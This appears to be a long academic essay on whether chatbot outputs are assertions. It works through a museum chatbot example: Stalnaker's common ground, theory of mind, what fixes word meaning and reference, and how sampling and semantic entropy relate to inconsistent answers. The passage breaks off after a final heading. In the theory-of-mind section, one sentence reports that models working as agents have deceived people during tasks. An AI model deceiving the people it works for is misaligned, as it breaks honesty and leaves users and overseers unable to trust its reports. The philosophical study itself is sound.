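In Jülich's main example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The certificate would set out the evidence, such as a committee's finding that payments bought favourable lease terms. It would also show how the system broke the claim into parts and which standard it applied, for example a $500,000 threshold. The citizen could then accept the committee's finding but challenge the threshold. Jülich thinks reliability isn't enough because a reliable chatbot that answered only "Yes" would give the citizen nothing specific to challenge.

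Jülich argues that a system could guarantee a certified yes or no in every case only if it had a procedure for settling every case. Where no such procedure exists, the designers must let it answer "Undetermined", let it give verdicts without proper grounds, or quietly remove the hard questions from its scope. Answering "Undetermined" keeps those questions in scope and does not mean that the claim lacks a truth value.

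The proposal avoids much of the dispute about chatbots' minds because it doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs or can assert anything. It also rules out lucky guesses, and it provides what Pagin found missing from the comparison with chess, because the organisation that deploys the system puts the rules in force by writing them down. But this makes it a rule for a new practice rather than a discovery about assertion. Cat owners and history teachers may assert a great deal that they couldn't document. Jülich asks more of machines because journalists and experts usually answer for their claims afterwards, whereas a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. That is a good reason when nobody has accepted responsibility, but a weaker one when an election office puts a chatbot on its own website and promises to correct its mistakes.

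It is also uncertain how many people would use the certificates. Jülich cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to check an answer to a political question. Jülich takes this to show that the grounds must be in place before the machine produces a statement. The result equally suggests that the benefit would come mostly from auditors and journalists, who would need the time and money to read the certificates.

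A certificate doesn't guarantee truth either. A chatbot that gave a registration deadline and attached last year's official notice would have some grounds for its statement, but the voter could still miss the deadline. The outcome would depend on whether the standard required a current notice and whether somebody enforced it. Museum opening hours are probably not important enough for Jülich's rule to apply, but a link to a dated page would serve much the same purpose with little effort, and the visitor could see if the page was three years old.

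## Common ground and what a chatbot's statement does to a conversation

Stalnaker starts from how a claim changes the conversation that follows, whereas the norms of assertion concern what a speaker needs before making a claim.

### Ruling out possibilities

Suppose a visitor doesn't know whether a museum opens on Mondays or whether entry is free. That leaves four possibilities. Stalnaker calls them the *context set*, the ways things might be given what the parties take for granted together. If the visitor accepts that the museum opens on Mondays, two possibilities remain, and if they also accept that entry is free, only one remains.

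| Possibility | At the start | After "open on Mondays" | After "entry is free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open on Mondays, free entry | Live | Live | Live |
| Open on Mondays, paid entry | Live | Live | Ruled out |
| Closed on Mondays, free entry | Live | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Closed on Mondays, paid entry | Live | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In this model, a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true, and accepting it removes all other possibilities from the context set. "If the museum is open on Mondays, entry is free" would rule out only the second row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, Stalnaker adds that an assertion should be true in some but not all of the possibilities in the context set. Otherwise it either contradicts what the parties already take for granted or repeats it.

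The museum is closed on Mondays, so a visitor who accepts the chatbot's false reply has ruled out the real situation. A correction then has to bring the two "closed" possibilities back. Cull (2016), in *Bipartite Assertion*, criticises Stalnaker's early account for allowing assertions only to remove possibilities. Stalnaker's later description of an assertion as a proposal to change the common ground avoids this problem.

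### Accepting without believing

Stalnaker explains in *Common Ground* (2002) that to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, ignoring for the moment the possibility that it is false. People usually accept a proposition because they believe it, but not always. For example, Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, but he also knows whom Alice means, so he doesn't correct her. It is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob doesn't believe it.

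Something is common ground only if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts it, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred and Barney that she is coming to town. If she writes to them separately, both men know, but only a joint message makes her visit common ground between them.

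If the visitor objects to the Monday reply ("Your leaflet says you're closed"), none of the four possibilities is ruled out. The reply may still have been an assertion. Ball, in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, points out that obvious lies are still assertions even though hearers reject them. Stalnaker can say that the speaker proposed a change to the common ground and the hearer rejected it.

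A hearer can also reject a claim but accept other information given with it. In *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, Caulfield describes disputing a plainly false claim that a chatbot kept defending. During the exchange, the chatbot mentioned that the LG model they were discussing came out in 2017 and might not support newer features of Caulfield's television, which Caulfield hadn't known.

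Sometimes the user supplies the falsehood. If a visitor asks "What time do you close on Mondays?" and the chatbot answers "At five", the visitor will take it for granted that the place opens on Mondays, though the chatbot never said so. Stalnaker calls it *accommodation* when something becomes common ground because one party recognises that the other already treats it as common ground. Bob's accommodation did no harm because nobody cared what was in the glass, but the chatbot should have corrected the visitor.

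### Why a noticed event is not enough

To show how events change what people take for granted, Stalnaker describes two Californians sitting together one evening when all the lights go out. Each notices and can tell that the other has noticed, so the power cut immediately becomes common ground. If they both took it for granted that the clocks stop in a power cut, it also becomes common ground that the clocks have stopped. Nobody has asserted anything, so changing the common ground can't be enough for assertion, and Stalnaker never claimed that it was.

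A chatbot's reply is also an event that people notice. Suppose two friends read "Yes, the museum is open on Mondays" on the same phone. It becomes common ground between them that these words appeared. If they also take it for granted that the museum's chatbot is usually right about such things, they will conclude that the museum is open on Mondays. That claim then enters their common ground without anyone proposing it, just as a temperature does when two parents read a thermometer together.

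So when a visitor accepts the reply and asks which galleries are open that day, this doesn't show that the chatbot proposed anything. A defender of chatbot assertion has to find some further difference between the reply and the power cut. One possible difference, based on Mark Jary's account as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that hearers of an assertion have safeguards. They can consider what the speaker believes and intends before accepting the claim, and they can penalise a speaker who misleads them. Visitors can refuse to accept a chatbot's reply, but parents can also refuse to accept a thermometer's reading, and they do so because they suspect a fault, not because they wonder what the thermometer intends. Users who doubt a chatbot's reply probably sometimes suspect a fault and sometimes wonder what the chatbot intends.

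Cull describes another attempt, by Max Kölbel, who takes the effect on the common ground from Stalnaker and adds a condition from Brandom. Whether the chatbot has asserted anything would then again depend on whether it can take on a commitment.

### What the chatbot's side could be

Common ground needs at least two parties. If they are the visitor and the museum, the claim that the museum is open on Mondays never becomes common ground in Stalnaker's sense, because the museum's staff don't know about the conversation and take for granted that the museum is closed that day. If the second party is the chatbot, something about it has to function as acceptance.

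The obvious candidate is the text of the conversation. A model's *context window* is the limited stretch of text it can take into account when computing the next token, and in a chat this normally includes the earlier turns. If the visitor asks "Is it free then?", the model can use those turns to work out that "then" means Monday. ESSLLI's *Conversational Grounding in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a summer-school workshop booklet, says that people can use shortened references like this once they have established a shared understanding, which they do by negotiating, clarifying and resolving uncertainties as they go.

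But the context window contains material that isn't common ground. The visitor can't see the museum's instructions or the records the system retrieved. Claims the visitor rejected stay in the window too, because a transcript lists what people said, not what they agreed on. The window can also lose material that is common ground. In a very long conversation, the system may drop or summarise the early turns while the visitor still assumes that both sides remember them.

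Stored memory lasts longer, but the user may not know what is in it, or may have changed their mind since. The developer decides what the system stores and shows to the user. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick 2025) offers a framework for evaluating developers' design choices, based on what it would mean for conversational agents to follow human practices for handling common ground.

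Attitudes would fit Stalnaker's definition best. The model would treat the Monday opening as settled and represent the visitor as doing the same. Accepting a claim for the purposes of a conversation is largely a matter of how one proceeds, so it seems easier for a model to accept something than to believe it. The model also wouldn't need endless layers of belief about belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common ground discusses, stop at three. But even the second layer requires some grasp of what the visitor thinks.

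### Whether a speaker must understand other minds

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to people, and to predict and explain what they do on that basis. Tiehen argues that language models lack it because they do not understand causes, and illustrates the problem with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. This could be because prayer caused rain or because, as the economists who studied the records think, long droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain.

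In symbols, P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain), but it doesn't follow that P(rain | do(prayer)) is greater too, where "do" means that somebody steps in and makes the prayer happen. Judea Pearl, who devised this notation, holds that no person or machine can get from the first kind of fact to the second without some causal assumptions to start from. Tiehen builds on this in five steps:

1. Language models learn only statistical associations and start with no causal assumptions, so they don't understand causes.
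2. Understanding beliefs and intentions means having a theory of what causes them and what they cause.
3. Language models therefore don't understand beliefs and intentions.
4. To assert something, a speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief by recognising that very intention.
5. Language models therefore can't assert anything.

Tiehen allows that a model's sentences have their conventional meaning and that models may have intentions about other things. Tiehen concedes that the argument may not apply if asserting something only means expressing a belief.

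The first step is doubtful for current models. The text they learn from includes reports of experiments and explanations like the economists', not just data like the table of prayers and rainfall. Tiehen could answer that a model learns only how causal words go together. But reinforcement learning adjusts a model based on the results of its own outputs, so the model learns from simple interventions, much as an agent does when it experiments with code.

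Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In one that Tiehen quotes, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. In a 2024 study that Tiehen cites, Winnie Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 and human adults on thoughts nested six deep (what one person knows that another believes that the first wants, and so on). GPT-4 answered 93% of the questions correctly and the adults 82%. Tiehen replies that although beliefs are hidden, the word "belief" appears in text, so a model could learn how such words go together without inferring any hidden causes.

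Higher scores alone can't answer that, and Tiehen suggests looking at behaviour instead. A system that understood minds should use this ability all the time to get what it wants, by lying, pleading, threatening or bargaining, and Tiehen found very little evidence of this. The evidence is stronger now, because models working as agents have deceived people during their tasks. The test was also rather one-sided, because a guard who never threatens or deceives visitors may understand them perfectly well, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may have little reason to do either. A fairer test would be whether the museum's chatbot realises that a visitor who keeps asking about "the new wing" has confused the museum with another one.

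Step 4 seems the weakest, because people often converse without the layered intention it requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion, Bernard Williams thought that a sincere assertion is simply the direct expression of a belief, and that only insincere speakers need intentions about what the hearer will think. Most three-year-olds fail tests like the one about the photo, yet they regularly tell their parents things. If any of this counts as assertion, however immature, speakers don't need the intention in step 4. Stalnaker's definition of common ground has a similar difficulty if we treat it as a condition speakers must meet rather than as an idealised model of conversation.

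### What an unchallenged statement permits

Normative accounts define common ground in terms of commitments, so they don't require beliefs about beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. If Barney says "Okay", they share a commitment to the truth of what Fred said. If Barney says "Are you sure? I've never seen any squirrels in our neighbourhood", he declines to share that commitment but accepts that Fred has made it. So even if a listener rejects a claim, it becomes common ground that the speaker has to answer for it.

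Cull discusses a related choice that David Lewis faced. The state of a conversation could be whatever the participants take for granted, or whatever the rules determine from what the participants have said. On the second option, a conversation with a chatbot could have a definite state even if the model had no attitudes, just as the position in a chess game doesn't depend on what the players remember.

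If the visitor doesn't challenge the Monday reply, the rules presumably let the visitor rely on it when planning the week. In Brandom's scorekeeping account, hearers are also entitled to repeat a claim on the speaker's authority. Ball objects that a person who repeats a lie in good faith has still told someone a falsehood, and the hearer may fairly complain. "I was told so" is an excuse, and people need excuses only when they have done something wrong. A translator who translates the same lie needs no excuse, because the translator hasn't asserted it.

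This seems right about the museum. If the visitor tells a friend to come on Monday, the friend can complain to the visitor, who can blame the chatbot's reply. The reply gave the visitor a reasonable basis for a plan and, if anyone asserted its content, grounds for a complaint against that party.

### Telling a record from a continued text

A good continuation of a conversation depends on what the parties have accepted, so a chatbot may keep a record of this even if, as a sceptic may say, it only continues a text. Keeping a record would not make the chatbot an asserter, since a secretary who takes minutes records what a meeting has accepted without proposing anything. But it would give the chatbot a side of the common ground, and researchers could look for it in cases where the text differs from what the parties have accepted.

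Suppositions are one such case. A visitor might write, "Suppose you opened on Mondays. How many more guards would you need?" and a few turns later ask, "So can I come on Monday?" A model that keeps a record would have dropped the supposition by then. Researchers could also state the false claim ten times in a conversation and its correction only once. If the model drifted back to the claim as the repetitions increased, the sceptic would have the better explanation.

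It also matters whether a model separates what it has been given from what the visitor knows. If the museum's hidden instructions mention roof repairs, a model that tracks common ground should tell the visitor about them before referring to "the repairs". In a group chat, it should explain them again to anyone who joined late, as Betty would have to for a friend she had left off her email.

The most direct evidence would come from the model's internal states. Researchers could train probes to detect whether the parties have accepted a claim, as distinct from whether it is true or merely appears in the text. They could then change that internal state without changing the conversation. If the model replied as though the visitor had never accepted the Monday opening, its replies would depend on a record of what the parties had accepted, and not just on the text of the conversation.

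## Do generated sentences have a definite meaning?

A visitor can accept or reject the Monday reply only if its words have a meaning. Meaningless outputs have no content for anyone to assert. Even if outputs are meaningful, most of the dispute remains, because someone can produce a meaningful sentence without asserting it, as the microphone test shows.

*Metasemantics* is the study of what gives words their meanings. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, warns against using theories about minds to answer metasemantic questions. A model might fail every test for having thoughts and still output meaningful words, because their meanings depend on a language that existed before the model.

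### How a name refers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use an example to show how little a speaker has to know in order to refer to someone. Luke, a student in a logic class, reads his first sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel was the one who proved it. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, his message is false because it is about Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

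They explain it through *externalism*, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. In Kripke's picture, somebody gives a person a name, and others pick it up and pass it on until it reaches the page Luke read. Luke's word refers to the person who was first given the name, whatever Luke believes. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes contain a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but referred to different liquids.

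If ants happen to trace Luke's sentence in the sand, no such chain connects it to Peano. A model trained on the page that Luke read is a harder case. Sceptics argue that the model receives only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols can't determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote "Peano" in those strings because of a chain that leads to Peano, and that the word has this history whether or not the model can detect it. Whether the model's own use of the name refers to Peano then depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses it. They think the model looks much more like a member than the ants do, because it takes part in conversations in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have proved that it is one.

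Kripke's own account requires someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from, and a language model may have no such intention. If I hear "Napoleon" and give that name to my pet aardvark, I am not referring to the emperor. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model doesn't need this intention, because training makes it apply words as the texts do, which keeps the reference the same. Green objects that models and people use words very differently, since a person who describes a beach ball as red, for example, may be looking at it. This objection seems to ask too much, because Koch needs only the reference to stay the same, and people often refer to things they have never seen.

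*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the names a model produces don't belong to human chains of use, and that they get their reference from the designers' intentions. Grindrod takes a middle position, based on Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. On this view, a model can use a name that people have established, but it can't be a "producer", roughly someone whose dealings with the named person keep others informed. For example, a museum's chatbot could refer to a curator by name, but only because people know the curator.

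### The argument that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of externalism but still conclude that outputs mean nothing. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the premise about meaning with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

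The argument is meant to apply to all words, not only ambiguous ones. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which English it is. In principle, any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something must connect each word to one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that corresponds to the word, and to speak because of a thought containing that concept.

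The premise about models rests on how they process text. A model's tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the model converts them into vectors (lists of numbers). Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any beliefs it has would be about which tokens tend to go together. The same kind of network can learn from protein structures or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything in its vectors shows that it is dealing with language.

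The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing. As Grindrod explains, older systems kept one fixed vector for each word, but a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, adjusts each vector to reflect the surrounding words, so "bat" gets different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. The more general worry, that people could interpret any set of numbers in many ways, applies just as much to the activity of Sita's nerve cells. The relevant fact about her is that her concepts explain what she says. Researchers have to investigate whether a model has states that play a similar role, and the fact that it learned by predicting tokens doesn't settle the question.

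An externalist might suggest that models defer to human usage. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm" because they defer to people who know the difference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring requires an intention to defer, which the owner of the aardvark lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen had allowed that some intention might be necessary, but thought a general intention to be part of a linguistic community could be enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this intention couldn't determine which of its two meanings "bat" has.

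They do allow for a speaker who doesn't know which meaning her words have. If Sita overhears a remark about a bat and reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", the original speaker's intention determines which kind of bat Sita's report is about. A chatbot may always be in Sita's position, but its sentences often draw on many writers, who may have meant different things, while Sita is passing on one person's remark.

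Hattiangadi and Schoubye introduce *ersatz meaning* to explain why outputs seem meaningful. Readers supply this meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions a bat, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. Like their account, Mallory's fictionalism starts from the premise that outputs have no literal meaning.

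Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that outputs derive their meaning from the text that people wrote, somewhat as a photocopy does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the copier preserves her text, whereas a model preserves only statistical patterns. If people had written the same strings but given the words very different meanings, training would have produced the same model and the same outputs. This is probably true, but it isn't a problem for externalists, who hold that people on Earth and Twin Earth can also be alike on the inside while their words refer to different things.

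### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Cappelen and Dever explain meaning by causes instead of intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they imagine SmartCredit, a system that gathers information about a mortgage applicant, Lucie, and rates her as high risk. They compare this information to a file, and propose that the file is about its *dominant causal source*, which is roughly where its most important information came from. The file can be about Lucie even if some of its information is really about somebody else.

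The dominant source can also change. Evans described a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later, the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but as more of the information the villagers associate with the name comes from the newcomer, it gradually starts to refer to the newcomer instead.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's information under that name, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This objection assumes that a model has a single file of information for each spelling, but a model whose vectors change with the context need not have one.

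A more serious difficulty is that Cappelen and Dever let interpreters' interests help determine which source is dominant, and favour the interpretation that gives interpreters the most knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend much the same rule for assigning ersatz meaning. The two sides could therefore read an output the same way and disagree only about whether the reading is correct or merely useful.

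Green tries to avoid these disputes with Austin's notion of a phatic act, which requires sensitivity to a sentence's grammar but no understanding of it. If a person who knows no Swahili utters "Mbwa anabweka" in this way, "Mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of the same sentence does not form words. This explains how people can say something true without knowing what they are saying. Green concludes that language models' words also have their usual meanings, because the models are sensitive to grammar. Unlike an account based on naming, this one also covers words such as "if" and "every".

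But sensitivity to grammar can't be the whole explanation. The person's words are Swahili words partly because of their history, since they came from speakers of Swahili.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give history a larger role. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the one for noise began as an imitation of a sound. In their view, which word a speaker has used depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced it, and on where that entry came from. The speaker's intention doesn't decide it, because people sometimes say a word they didn't mean to say. Someone who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" has uttered a false sentence, and would lose the point in a quiz. If a doctor accidentally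 sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test, the nurse has followed the message.

Stone and Stojnić argue that models also select words in the relevant sense. During training, a model's vectors for "racket" in texts about tennis move away from its vectors for "racket" in texts about loud noises. The selected word then has its ordinary meaning, they say, whatever the model does or doesn't intend. Stone and Stojnić treat the aardvark's name as a new word that happens to be spelled like the emperor's.

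Pronouns are harder, because "he" can refer to almost any man. Stone and Stojnić claim that rules of the language also settle what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the poke was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence draws a parallel. As evidence that these are rules and not just clues to a speaker's intention, they cite "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan's gender, although it would make sense if "her" meant Thatcher. A few examples can't show that rules settle every pronoun, but in these cases the theory can explain the reference without appealing to a speaker's intention.

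Stone and Stojnić's theory also explains the example of Sita. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. Her case therefore doesn't favour Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory, whereas slips of the tongue do favour Stone and Stojnić's. Their theory seems to be the better explanation of ordinary sentences.

The view that names get their reference from a chain of earlier use is less convincing for names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe that person's life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matches Robespierre's. No chain of use connects that name to Robespierre, so they conclude that if the name refers to him, GPT-4 must have intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply that a friend playing the same game might have the politician Paul Barras in mind, misremember the facts, and produce a text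 that fits Robespierre instead. The friend could fairly say that the text was a bad description of Barras.

Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot can output meaningful sentences without intentionally following the rules of a language, much as a chess computer can castle. They do not conclude that chatbots assert anything, or even mean what they output. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, similarly holds that human words get meaning both from speakers' attitudes and from the language, while a model's words get it only from the language. Critics of chatbots have a reason to accept that the outputs are meaningful, because to complain that a chatbot has invented a quotation, they must assume that its sentence about the quotation has a meaning and is false.

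### Two men called Peter Lund

Suppose two men are named Peter Lund. One is a curator at a museum, and the other is an accountant convicted of fraud. The training text for the museum's chatbot mentions both, often without making clear which is which. A visitor asks the chatbot about the curator who is giving Friday's talk, and it answers, "Peter Lund is a curator at the museum. He has a conviction for fraud."

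The table applies each account to the second sentence.

| Account | Whom is "He has a conviction for fraud" about? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nobody, though the visitor will take it to be about the curator | Neither true nor false |
| Chains of use (Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch) | The man whose chain this use of the name continues, if there is a fact about which chain that is | Only if it is the accountant |
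| Cappelen and Dever | The dominant source of the information under the name, which depends partly on what interpreters want to know | Only if it is the accountant |
| Green | Probably the curator, because the context makes this the likely reading of an ambiguous name | Probably false |
| Stone and Stojnić | The man whose name the model selected in the first sentence, because "he" refers back to it | Only if it is the accountant |
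| Designers' intentions (*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*) | The curator, because the model's function is to answer the visitor's question | False |

Cappelen and Dever's account could have an odd result. If newspapers covered the accountant's trial heavily, most of the model's information about "Peter Lund" might come from the accountant, and the name would then refer to him. The output would contain a false sentence about where the accountant works and a true one about his conviction. But every visitor would think the curator was the fraudster, and the curator might well sue for defamation. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this result by giving weight to the fact that visitors want to know about the curator.

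Chains of use give the least guidance, because the training text contains a chain for each man and the theory doesn't determine which one the output continues. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) complains more generally that externalism connects a model's words to earlier human uses but leaves reference "underdescribed". Stone and Stojnić have a clearer answer if the model has learned to separate the two names, but if it has blended them, it may not have selected either. They allow that an output may occasionally contain no word, but it would be strange to say this about an answer that every visitor understands.

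Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people have the same problem on a smaller scale. A museum guard who had read about both men and thought they were one person might give the visitor the same answer. The guard would intend to talk about both the curator and the man with the conviction. Most of us would still say the guard had told the visitor something false about the curator, because that was the man the visitor had asked about. It seems reasonable to judge the chatbot's sentence the same way.

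If the visitor had asked a general-purpose chatbot only "Who is Peter Lund?", and the answer had mixed details of the two men's lives, there might be no fact about which man it described. Green accepts this for a model trained on texts about both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate. But occasional indeterminacy doesn't make every output meaningless. Out of context, "the museum" in the Monday reply could refer to thousands of places, but the visitor asked on one museum's website whether it was open, so the reply refers to that museum.

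### What each view of assertion needs

Anyone who thinks that chatbots make assertions of their own has to reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion. They could use Stone and Stojnić's account to argue that the outputs have content, but they would still have to explain what gives the outputs assertoric force. Cappelen and Dever likewise treat commitment as a further question after reference. The proto-assertion view also needs outputs to have some content, though perhaps not always definite content, since adults don't always know exactly what a toddler's "zoo!" means.

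On the proxy view, the sentence must also have a content, but the chatbot's intentions may not have to supply it. The museum intends visitors to read the chatbot's text as English and as an answer to their question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might object that this intention is too general to fix the meaning of a particular sentence. But in a bank's form letter, "you" refers to each customer who receives it, even though the people who designed the letter never met them. Similarly, the museum's general intention could make "Peter Lund" in the chatbot's sentence refer to the curator. It could not as easily determine which of two readings is correct if both answer the visitor's question.

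Those who think that models assert nothing can argue that outputs are meaningless, but most of them don't need to. Tiehen accepts that a model's sentences have their conventional meanings and denies only that the model performs speech acts with them. Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanctions would also be unaffected if every output had a definite meaning. Even fictionalists could give up the claim that outputs are meaningless, because an actor's lines are meaningful and the audience still only pretends that the character is speaking.

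Whether outputs are meaningful also affects what the visitor can complain about. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the visitor supplied the interpretation that misled them. If the words have their ordinary meaning, the sentence in the chat window was false, regardless of who, if anyone, asserted it.

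## When the same question gets different answers, which one is the claim?

A visitor asks the chatbot on a museum's website whether the museum is open on Mondays, and it answers yes. A minute later, another visitor types the same question, and it answers no. Both answers have a definite meaning, and only the second is true. If a guard gave two visitors opposite answers, we would assume that the guard had misspoken or had learned something in between. A chatbot's answers can differ when only a random number has changed, so it is unclear which answer, if any, is its claim.

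### How one question gets several answers

The sampler is a short program, separate from the neural network, that draws each token from the network's probabilities. *Heads or Tails* (2025) counts the sampler and the network together as the language model, and treats its output as fully determined by the input and the random numbers.

Sampling at temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, so a token twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is four times as likely at 0.5 and about a thousand times as likely at 0.1. At zero, the sampler takes the most probable token. Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities describes another setting, *nucleus sampling*, as the standard approach. The sampler ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, and draws only from those.

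These settings can change which answers visitors see. Suppose, with invented figures, that the museum's chatbot can begin its reply in six ways, and that the first token settles the answer:

| First token | Probability | The answer it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.20 | Open |
| "The" | 0.19 | Closed |
| "No" | 0.17 | Closed |
| "We" | 0.17 | Closed |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.17 | Closed |
| "I" | 0.10 | Doesn't know |

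At a temperature of 1, about 70% of visitors read that the museum is closed. At a temperature of 0, they all read that it is open, because "Yes" is the most probable first token, even though "closed" is by far the most probable answer. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.85 excludes the token "I", so no visitor gets the answer "I don't know."

Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that sensitivity to context can't explain inconsistent answers of this kind. A person can say "It's raining" at noon and deny it at two without contradicting themselves, because the sentence's truth depends on when it is said. But two visitors who ask about Mondays within a minute of each other are asking about the same fact.

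Even at temperature zero, which should give every visitor the same answer, the same question often gets different ones. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this to rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the steps. Adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number can give 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one is chosen. The researchers gave one of the Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New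 York City". When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

A visitor might therefore read "open" because the server happened to be busy. Removing this variation makes the output repeatable, but doesn't show that the repeatable answer has any special standing. Jülich similarly argues that having a definite output doesn't entitle a system to assert it.

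### Ten answers about Monday

Suppose an evaluator asks the chatbot the visitor's question ten times. Seven answers say that the museum is closed on Mondays, one says that the chatbot doesn't know, and two say that the museum is open, which is the answer the visitor got.

The wording of the ten answers may differ every time, so the evaluator has to group them by meaning before counting. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to do this automatically. A smaller model checks whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question, and puts them in the same group only if both do. The next step is to calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Kuhn and colleagues call the result *semantic entropy*. For the ten answers it is

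−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The result would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and 1.10 if the three meanings were equally common. A value of 0.80 represents as much uncertainty as a choice among about 2.2 equally likely answers. Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would give 2.30, which would make the chatbot look far more uncertain about Mondays than it is.

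The figure measures how much the meaning varies from sample to sample. It doesn't indicate which answer is true or which is most common, since seven answers of "open" and two of "closed" would also give 0.80. It also depends on how the evaluator treats "I don't know". Leaving it out reduces the entropy to 0.53.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the method to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. The researchers drew ten samples per question and tested 30 combinations of models and tasks. If we pick one wrong and one right answer at random, semantic entropy is higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time. The figure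 is 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, and it would be 50% for guessing.

Grouping can go wrong in small ways. The method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, which raised a false alarm. It would presumably also separate the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, because being born in Queens implies being born in New York City but not the reverse. More seriously, the method can't catch an error the model makes every time. If the museum's chatbot copies "open on Mondays" from an old page, all ten answers may agree, giving an entropy of zero.

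### Five candidates for the claim

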